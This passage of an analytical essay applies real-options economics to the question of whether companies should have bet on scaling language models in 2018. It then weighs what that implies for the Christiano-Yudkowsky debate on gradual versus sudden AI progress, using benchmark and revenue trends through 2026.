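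*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) found that, under reasonable assumptions, it is best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs. By that standard, a $1 billion bet with a 5% chance of success would need a payoff of $40 billion instead of $20 billion.

The widget company learns next year's price whether or not it builds. Nobody could learn what a much larger language model would do unless someone trained one. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, shows why this matters with two small examples:

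- A project pays $2.80 when complete. The first stage costs $1, and there is a 50% chance that it finishes the job. Otherwise a second stage costs another $4. The expected cost of finishing is $3, so the project looks like a loss. But the company can give up after the first stage, and starting on those terms is worth −$1 + 0.5 × $2.80, or $0.40.
- A project pays $3.20 and costs $3 today. Next year the cost will be $2 or $4, with equal probability. Investing today earns $0.20, while waiting and investing only if the cost falls earns $0.60 on average.

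The company should start in the first example because only working on the project reveals how hard it is, but wait in the second because prices change whether or not it starts. Scaling in 2018 involved both problems, since only a training run could reveal what a larger model would do, while the price of computation kept falling whether or not anyone trained one.

Falling hardware prices were a good reason to delay a doubtful commitment, but not to delay a test. Suppose the price of computation halves every two and a half years, computation makes up the whole cost, and the interest rate is 10%. A year's delay then cuts the cost of the $1 billion bet to $758 million. For an investor who would break even by betting at once, waiting a year is worth $220 million. For one who has already run a successful pilot, waiting lowers the value of the bet from $2.83 billion to $2.79 billion, because the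 payoff also comes a year later. Postponing the whole plan, including the pilot, lowers its value from $655 million to $649 million.

Pindyck notes that a company may have to invest quickly to keep competitors out, which makes waiting more expensive. But a company can also let a competitor pay for the first large training run and learn from the result. If every company waits, nobody does the run, and the industry spends too little on learning whether scaling works, even though each company may be acting sensibly.

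### Huge payoffs and confident insiders

Some advocates of scaling expected it to lead to machines as intelligent as people, which would be worth far more than $20 billion. If such machines were worth $1 trillion, a 0.1% chance of building them would be enough to justify spending $1 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but supporters of household robots, quantum computers or simulated brains could have made the same argument in 2018.

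The argument is also extremely sensitive to the assumed chance of success. If that chance were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the same bet would lose 90% of its cost on average, and no evidence from 2018 could distinguish between the two probabilities. Baidu's curves gave scaling an advantage over many other ambitious projects, but they measured only prediction error and were not evidence of a $1 trillion prize.

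A more modest argument is that some insiders already knew scaling would work. Dario Amodei had written his memo on the importance of computation by 2018, but outsiders couldn't read it. They could see only that people at OpenAI were confident, and founders nearly always are. Suppose 80% of founders with a good idea seem confident, and 60% of founders with a bad idea do too. An investor who initially thinks an idea has a 5% chance of being good should raise that estimate to 6.6% after meeting a confident founder.

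The evidence behind the confidence would have been more useful to an investor than the confidence itself. Given the figures above, someone inside OpenAI who honestly believed in a 30% chance could reasonably have bet immediately. An outsider could have come closer to knowing what the insider knew by buying a small stake that included access to the experiments. This again favours making a small investment to learn more before making a large one.

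### Other expensive bets

In 2018 scaling was one of many ambitious projects competing for money. Suppose an investor had 20 candidates like the one in the example, each with an independent 5% chance of paying off. Betting on all of them would cost $20 billion, while testing them all would cost $200 million. On average, about 4.7 of the 20 pilots would succeed, and about 0.9 of those would be for projects that pay off. The investor would still need almost $5 billion to bet on every project that passed. Competition for money was therefore a much stronger argument against a large commitment than against a pilot.

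The record of other large bets helps to show whether 5% was too gloomy. Three well-known ones were under way at the time.

| Bet | Money | Result | Known by the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Brain Project, a European attempt to simulate the brain | About €1 billion planned, about €600 million spent | Brain maps and shared computing tools by 2023, but no simulation of a whole human brain | Hundreds of neuroscientists had protested in 2014, and the project had changed its leadership |
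| IBM Watson Health, which applied AI to medicine | About $4 billion on acquisitions | IBM sold most of the business in 2022, reportedly for just over $1 billion | A leading cancer centre in Texas had shelved its Watson project after spending $62 million |
| Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company | More than $10 billion | General Motors stopped funding the taxis in 2024 | Still undecided, with Honda and SoftBank promising billions that year |

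An investor at the end of 2018 could already see that two of these projects were in trouble. Self-driving cars were harder to judge, and still are. Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, so the technology works, but many of the companies that funded the work on self-driving got little back. Scaling AI could also have produced a useful technology but disappointed its investors.

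These projects are famous partly because they disappointed people, so they can't supply a true base rate. Three failures would be weak evidence even if someone had picked them at random. Three bets would all fail 86% of the time if each had a 5% chance of success, and 34% of the time if each had a 30% chance.

Watson is more useful as a warning about pilot projects. In 2011 it beat two champions on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, an impressive public test of its ability to answer questions. But quiz questions have short, known answers, and advising a doctor on a cancer patient is a different problem. IBM then spent billions on something the quiz had not tested. A laboratory that measured only its language models' loss in 2018 would have risked the same mistake.

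Misleading successes like Watson's may be more common than the 20% assumed in the example. If half of all unpromising methods passed the pilot, a success would raise the probability from 5% to only 8.7%. The plan would still be worth $370 million. But a sceptic who started at 2% would reach only 3.5% after a success, below the 5% needed for the bet, and so would have no reason to pay for the pilot.

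### Why booms look foreseeable afterwards

Finance has a similar problem with hindsight. Share prices often soar when a new technology spreads and then collapse, and people later wonder how investors could have missed the bubble. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pástor and Veronesi (2009) argue that such a pattern can be obvious afterwards and still impossible to predict.

In their model, a new technology appears and nobody knows whether it will raise or lower productivity. People dislike risk, so they should first try it on a small scale, which costs nothing in the model, and adopt it widely only if the results are good enough. The required standard rises with the cost of switching and the remaining uncertainty. Immediate adoption makes sense only for people who are optimistic from the start, much as betting at once beats the pilot only above 29% in the example.

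In the model, this gradual learning drives share prices. While the technology is used on a small scale, its failure would hurt few people, and investors can spread the risk across their other holdings. Good news raises expected profits, so prices climb. But good news also makes it more likely that the whole economy will come to depend on the technology, and investors can't diversify away a risk that affects everything. They demand a higher return, which lowers the price they will pay. Eventually this effect outweighs the rise in expected profits, and prices fall.

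Investors in the model never expect the fall in share prices, and on average they earn a fair return. The bubble appears because historians look only at technologies that succeeded. Most experiments never spread, and their share prices don't follow this pattern. Pástor and Veronesi call this an *ex post* selection bias. The same bias makes it seem obvious that companies should have invested in scaling, since people compare scaling with what those companies did instead of with everything else they might have funded.

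Their explanation of falling prices is now in dispute. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the original model and found that, with its standard settings, prices collapse only if people must decide whether to adopt on a fixed date. When people can choose the best moment to adopt, prices rise steadily. The explanation also requires prices to fall while expected profits are still rising, but in the dot-com crash profitability fell sharply along with prices.

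This criticism removes much of the case that bubbles result from rational learning. The advice to experiment before adopting still stands, because Gutierrez and Ready dispute how prices move, not the value of small trials. The warning about selection also stands, because it depends on which technologies historians choose to study.

### Cheap tests and large commitments

A large technology company should have paid for tests of scaling in 2018. With the figures in the example, a $10 million pilot needed only slightly more than a 1% chance of success to be justified, if the company could keep most of a $20 billion prize. Google and Microsoft had their own computers and products that better language models might improve. Baidu had already run tests of this kind, and OpenAI was moving towards larger ones. Other companies may have run some without publishing them, so it is hard to say how much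 they neglected. The underspending probably came to tens of millions of dollars at most.

A private commitment of $1 billion at the end of 2018 was much harder to defend. It would have broken even at a 5% chance of success, lost money on more cautious estimates, and lost heavily if rivals could copy the result. It would have been reasonable for an optimist to make the bet and for most companies to decline it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, after GPT-2 and BERT had supplied some of the missing evidence, so its decision was closer to a bet made after a pilot.

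The argument for public spending was stronger, especially for tests with published results. A private company had little reason to pay for knowledge that its competitors could use, but a government could count the competitors' gains as a benefit. If the public return was four times the private return, a $1 billion public commitment needed only a 1.25% chance of success. But the same multiple would apply to other research, including the Human Brain Project. The multiple therefore supports spending more on research in general, and an official would still have needed evidence about scaling in particular to choose it over the alternatives.

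## What unknown returns imply for sudden or gradual progress

The evidence of 2018 justified a cheap test of scaling but hardly a $1 billion commitment, so a rational company could have passed up a very large gain. A well-known argument for gradual AI progress, which Paul Christiano made in his February 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, depends on companies not doing this. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a modest effect on the economy to transforming the world. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. It now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute that followed. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% today, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be extremely fast by historical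 standards.

### The market argument

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage and then argued about it with its author. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), contains the main steps of the argument:

1. Before anyone can build an extremely capable AI, somebody can build a slightly less capable one.
2. The slightly weaker AI would be almost as valuable, whether in profit or in military power.
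3. People want profit and power, so they look for valuable improvements and pay for them early.
4. Somebody will therefore build the weaker AI first, as soon as it is worth its cost.
5. The usefulness of AI therefore grows in many small steps.

Christiano also put it in terms of money. If a group can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth spending half that sum on an AI that would only transform the world. Its owner would have had six months of enormous profits.

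The first step holds well for language models if one measures loss. On GPT-3's curve, halving the computation raises the loss by only 3.4%. Yudkowsky objected mainly to the second step, because a small technical difference can have a huge effect. In a nuclear chain reaction, each splitting atom sets off a certain number of further splits on average. After 10,000 rounds, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size if that number is 0.999, but grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.001. He also pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains closely resemble ours but who have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world.

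Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI developers aim directly at usefulness. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his point with a company that makes brilliant products but has no sales department. Its sales would leap when the chief executive opened one, but only because the executive, unconcerned with profit, had neglected to do so for years.

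Underinvestment before 2020 would count against Christiano. If Google and Microsoft had good reason to expect large profits from a model like GPT-3 and ignored them, the third step failed in the AI industry itself. Another improvement could then go unused until somebody spent enough on it to take it from useless to overpowering at once. Christiano listed AI laboratories "failing to make investments in scaling" among the observations that seemed to favour Yudkowsky, although he thought the evidence on the other side was stronger.

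### What an efficient market can miss

Christiano can use the hindsight objection in his defence. A market is efficient with respect to the available information if nobody can use that information to find an investment with an unusually good expected return. By that standard, investors who declined to invest in scaling when the odds were poor made no mistake, even though scaling later worked.

This defends the rationality of investors, but not the prediction of gradual progress. An efficient market can still jump when there is news. Ignoring its cost, the bet from the previous section, a 5% chance of $20 billion, is worth $1 billion. If somebody builds the model and it works, that value rises twentyfold at once, although nobody has made a mistake. Efficiency means that investors can't profitably predict such a jump from what they already know, but it doesn't limit the size of the jump.

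Intermediate tests, which in Christiano's argument are the weaker AIs, make the jump smaller. After a successful $10 million pilot, the chance of success was 19.1%, which makes the bet worth $3.8 billion. The twentyfold rise then happens in two steps, the first about 3.8-fold and the second about 5.2-fold. With three tests in between, it could happen in four steps of about 2.1-fold each. Progress is gradual only if there are enough informative tests between ignorance and success and somebody funds them.

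Yudkowsky found the same gap in the argument using the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something that people could know but few yet do. He read Christiano's essay as assuming that there were no secrets about AI, so nobody could spend $1 billion on the decisive approach before somebody else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thought this possible, and saw something like it in chip manufacturing, but he considered it unusual. High spending across a field doesn't guarantee that anyone is funding the part that matters. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for very little of the world's spending on better ways to travel, and one fairly small team built AlphaGo while other companies were investing billions in better software.

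OpenAI's own history supports him on this, since the computing that Sam Altman requested from Microsoft in 2017 was for a video game.

Ignorance can also become too convenient a defence, since anyone can excuse a missed gain by saying that nobody knew. The defence is meaningful only when tied to what people knew on a particular date. In 2018, it would excuse a company that declined the $1 billion bet, but not one that refused the pilot even though it could have kept most of the gains.

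### Ignorance and neglect as causes of idle gains

Under all three positions on whether people could have foreseen the returns to scaling, a gain was available but unused, and news could prompt people to use it. The positions differ on what would prevent this from happening again.

| Why the gain lay idle | What releases it | Would more money and attention prevent a repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| People had the evidence but neglected it | A rival's success, or a decision maker who takes the evidence seriously | Partly, because competition punishes neglect |
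| A cheap test would have revealed it, but nobody ran the test | The test | Mostly, if somebody thinks of the right test |
| Nobody could know until somebody built the model | The finished model | No, but smaller steps between models would limit the surprise |

If neglect caused the sudden progress, higher stakes should make progress more gradual, and Christiano expects that they will. He predicted that companies would eventually spend so much on every relevant technology that only a shortage of skilled people would limit them. In his view, large improvements are easy to find where little money has been spent, while leading projects in a well-funded field have already made the easy ones. AlphaGo's jump came from a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the standard, and he estimated that the jump equaled only a few years of ordinary progress.

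Yudkowsky doubted that attention has this effect. He observed that rich countries had not rushed to build more vaccine factories during the Covid-19 pandemic once they had mostly supplied themselves, although everyone could see the benefit. That example fits AI imperfectly, because he blamed regulation and politics, which constrain a company much less when it decides what to train. Christiano, on the other side of the debate, gave a better example. He thought Nvidia was selling AI chips at ten times their cost and that competition would erode this markup. He admitted, however, that Google had competed less hard for these customers than he had expected, although everyone could see the large profit.

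More money helps most in finding gains that a cheap test could reveal. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, and 1% of that would pay for 34 pilots of $10 million each. But the gains still unused after a thorough search would tend to be those that nobody had thought to test or for which small models gave misleading results, as they did for instruction training.

Even if nobody can know the returns to scaling a model until somebody builds it, high costs can limit the surprise, because very expensive projects are harder to enlarge suddenly. GPT-3 took roughly a hundred times the computation of GPT-2, which was affordable because the run cost only about $5 million. A hundredfold increase on a $1 billion run would cost $100 billion. Epoch AI estimated that training costs tripled each year from 2009 to 2022, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes more than four years. Christiano acknowledged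 an exception, saying his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the industry went from $100 billion of research spending over its whole history to $1 trillion in a single year.

Smaller steps help only if people recognise what each one shows. Microsoft's Turing-NLG came out a few months before GPT-3, with a tenth of its parameters, and did not set off a rush to invest. A weaker version came first, as the market argument predicts, but it did not show how valuable the next one would be. Yudkowsky had described the possibility that a slightly worse AI might exist without producing the exciting result that persuades a board to spend $100 million on scaling.

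The risk that competitors will copy a gain can also keep people from pursuing it, and news of a success doesn't remove that risk. Better investment terms can reduce it, as Microsoft's did in 2019.

### How quickly news releases an idle gain

Once GPT-3 existed, rivals knew it could be built, as Norbert Wiener had remarked of the atomic bomb. In 2020, people discussing GPT-3 online asked whether there was an "AI overhang", meaning that companies might already have the money and hardware for far larger models and lack only the belief that building them would be worthwhile. If so, AI abilities could improve suddenly once the companies changed their minds.

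One participant doubted that rival companies would change their minds quickly, and compared them to carmakers, who had known for years that electric cars were the future but had been slow to build them. Several rivals built comparable models within about two years, which was faster than the comparison suggested but not a sudden jump. Each company had to be convinced, and also had to gather processors and text and learn to train at that scale.

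This delay is some evidence for gradual progress, but the next discovery may not have a similar delay. Scaling required long new training runs, whereas anyone with access to GPT-3 could use the discovery that it solved hard problems better when asked to write out its reasoning. A better training method that ran on computers companies already owned would take longer to use than that prompting technique but less time than scaling did. Heavy spending makes overlooked gains rarer, because more people are searching for them, but it also lets companies exploit the remaining ones faster, because they already have the hardware.

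### Straight lines drawn afterwards

The two men also disagreed about what the past showed, and each accused the other of relying on hindsight. Yudkowsky guaranteed that even after the fastest takeoff, somebody would find earlier systems that had foreshadowed it. He wrote that people can always draw a straight line in hindsight "once they know which graph to draw". Branwen raised the same objection to Barnett's perplexity trend.

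*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, though nobody can measure it directly. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about progress on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. Historians later identify the right measure and correctly conclude that the rate of progress never changed, but nobody could have used their graph beforehand.

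Long lists of technologies that improved smoothly are weaker evidence of gradual progress because whoever compiles them chooses each measure knowing the outcome. The lists still have some value, since measures that people already cared about and tracked at the time, such as the strength of chess programs, leave much less room for choosing in hindsight.

Christiano raised the same objection against Yudkowsky, who had written that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 caught believers in smooth progress "flatfooted". Christiano said that nobody can claim such a victory without having said beforehand what to expect. He offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology, and said that bets made in advance would correct for his own hindsight bias too. Yudkowsky agreed with the principle, but said it also meant that Christiano could not just say afterwards that GPT-3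 had not surprised him. Yudkowsky gave Dario Amodei some credit for having clearly predicted GPT-3, although outsiders could not have read Amodei's memo in 2018.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had great difficulty finding anything to bet on, and the Olympiad forecasts were a rare exception. They also considered Codex, the coding program OpenAI had released that summer. Christiano expected its revenue to start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. That is a reasonable position for someone who thinks the future is hard to predict, but a forecaster who allows for so many outcomes gains little credit when one of them happens.

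Yudkowsky explained that he expected business as usual until a sudden change near the end, so the two views would agree about most of the years before it. Christiano replied, correctly, that in that case those years could not vindicate Yudkowsky either. This limits what either of them can conclude from the neglect of scaling. Neither pointed to a forecast from before GPT-3 that named a model size and what a model of that size could do. The neglect can still be evidence about how markets work, but it isn't a successful prediction for either side.

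### Progress under heavy spending

Christiano's argument applies best where a lot of money is at stake, so the years since 2024 are a better test of it than 2018. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent around $10 billion a year on AI research and development. OpenAI's total spending in 2025 was more than three times that.

The overall trend has been steady. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

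On one new test the picture was very different. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. These are the foundation's verified scores:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Score divided by the share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 0.43 |
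| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.68 |

Astra's 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard set-up, which the foundation treats as the like-for-like figure. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a set-up that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The extra 37 points therefore came from the software around the model, not from progress over time.

Christiano's side can cite the index as evidence, since it covers many tests and stayed close to its trend even when Astra more than doubled the July score on ARC-AGI-3. His view also allows fast gains on tasks people have only just begun to work on, and developers had had little time to work on ARC-AGI-3, which was new in March.

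The results on this test support Yudkowsky's side. Models went from solving almost none of these puzzles to solving most of them within six months, and someone who watched only the index would have had no warning. Enormous spending did not prevent the jump, and an average over many tests can hide others like it. The index's own growth rate has also changed. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which puts the earlier rate near 8 points a year. A forecast that extended the earlier rate to September 2026 would have been more than a year behind the actual index.

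The last column of the table shows how easy it is to draw a straight line in hindsight. It divides each score by the share of the test that the model missed. This ratio grew 86-fold in the four months to July and about fourfold in the next six weeks, which is roughly a threefold increase per month in both periods. On a logarithmic graph, the jump becomes a nearly straight line. But the line is based on only three points, and nobody had reason to choose this measure before seeing them. Extending the line gives a forecast of about 93% in early November 2026, which has a fair chance of being wrong.

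Christiano's prediction is about usefulness, which neither the index nor the test measures. Revenue is closer to a measure of usefulness, and it has grown continuously but much faster than he expected of Codex. His guess implies at most $320 million a year after five doublings. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, and if only 1% of that came from writing software, it would be $680 million at an annual rate.

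Growth can therefore be continuous and still leave little time to react. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. A model by the researcher Tom Davidson predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Christiano himself, who gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, described AI research speeding up so that progress doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3. If that pattern continued, all the doublings would take two years in total.
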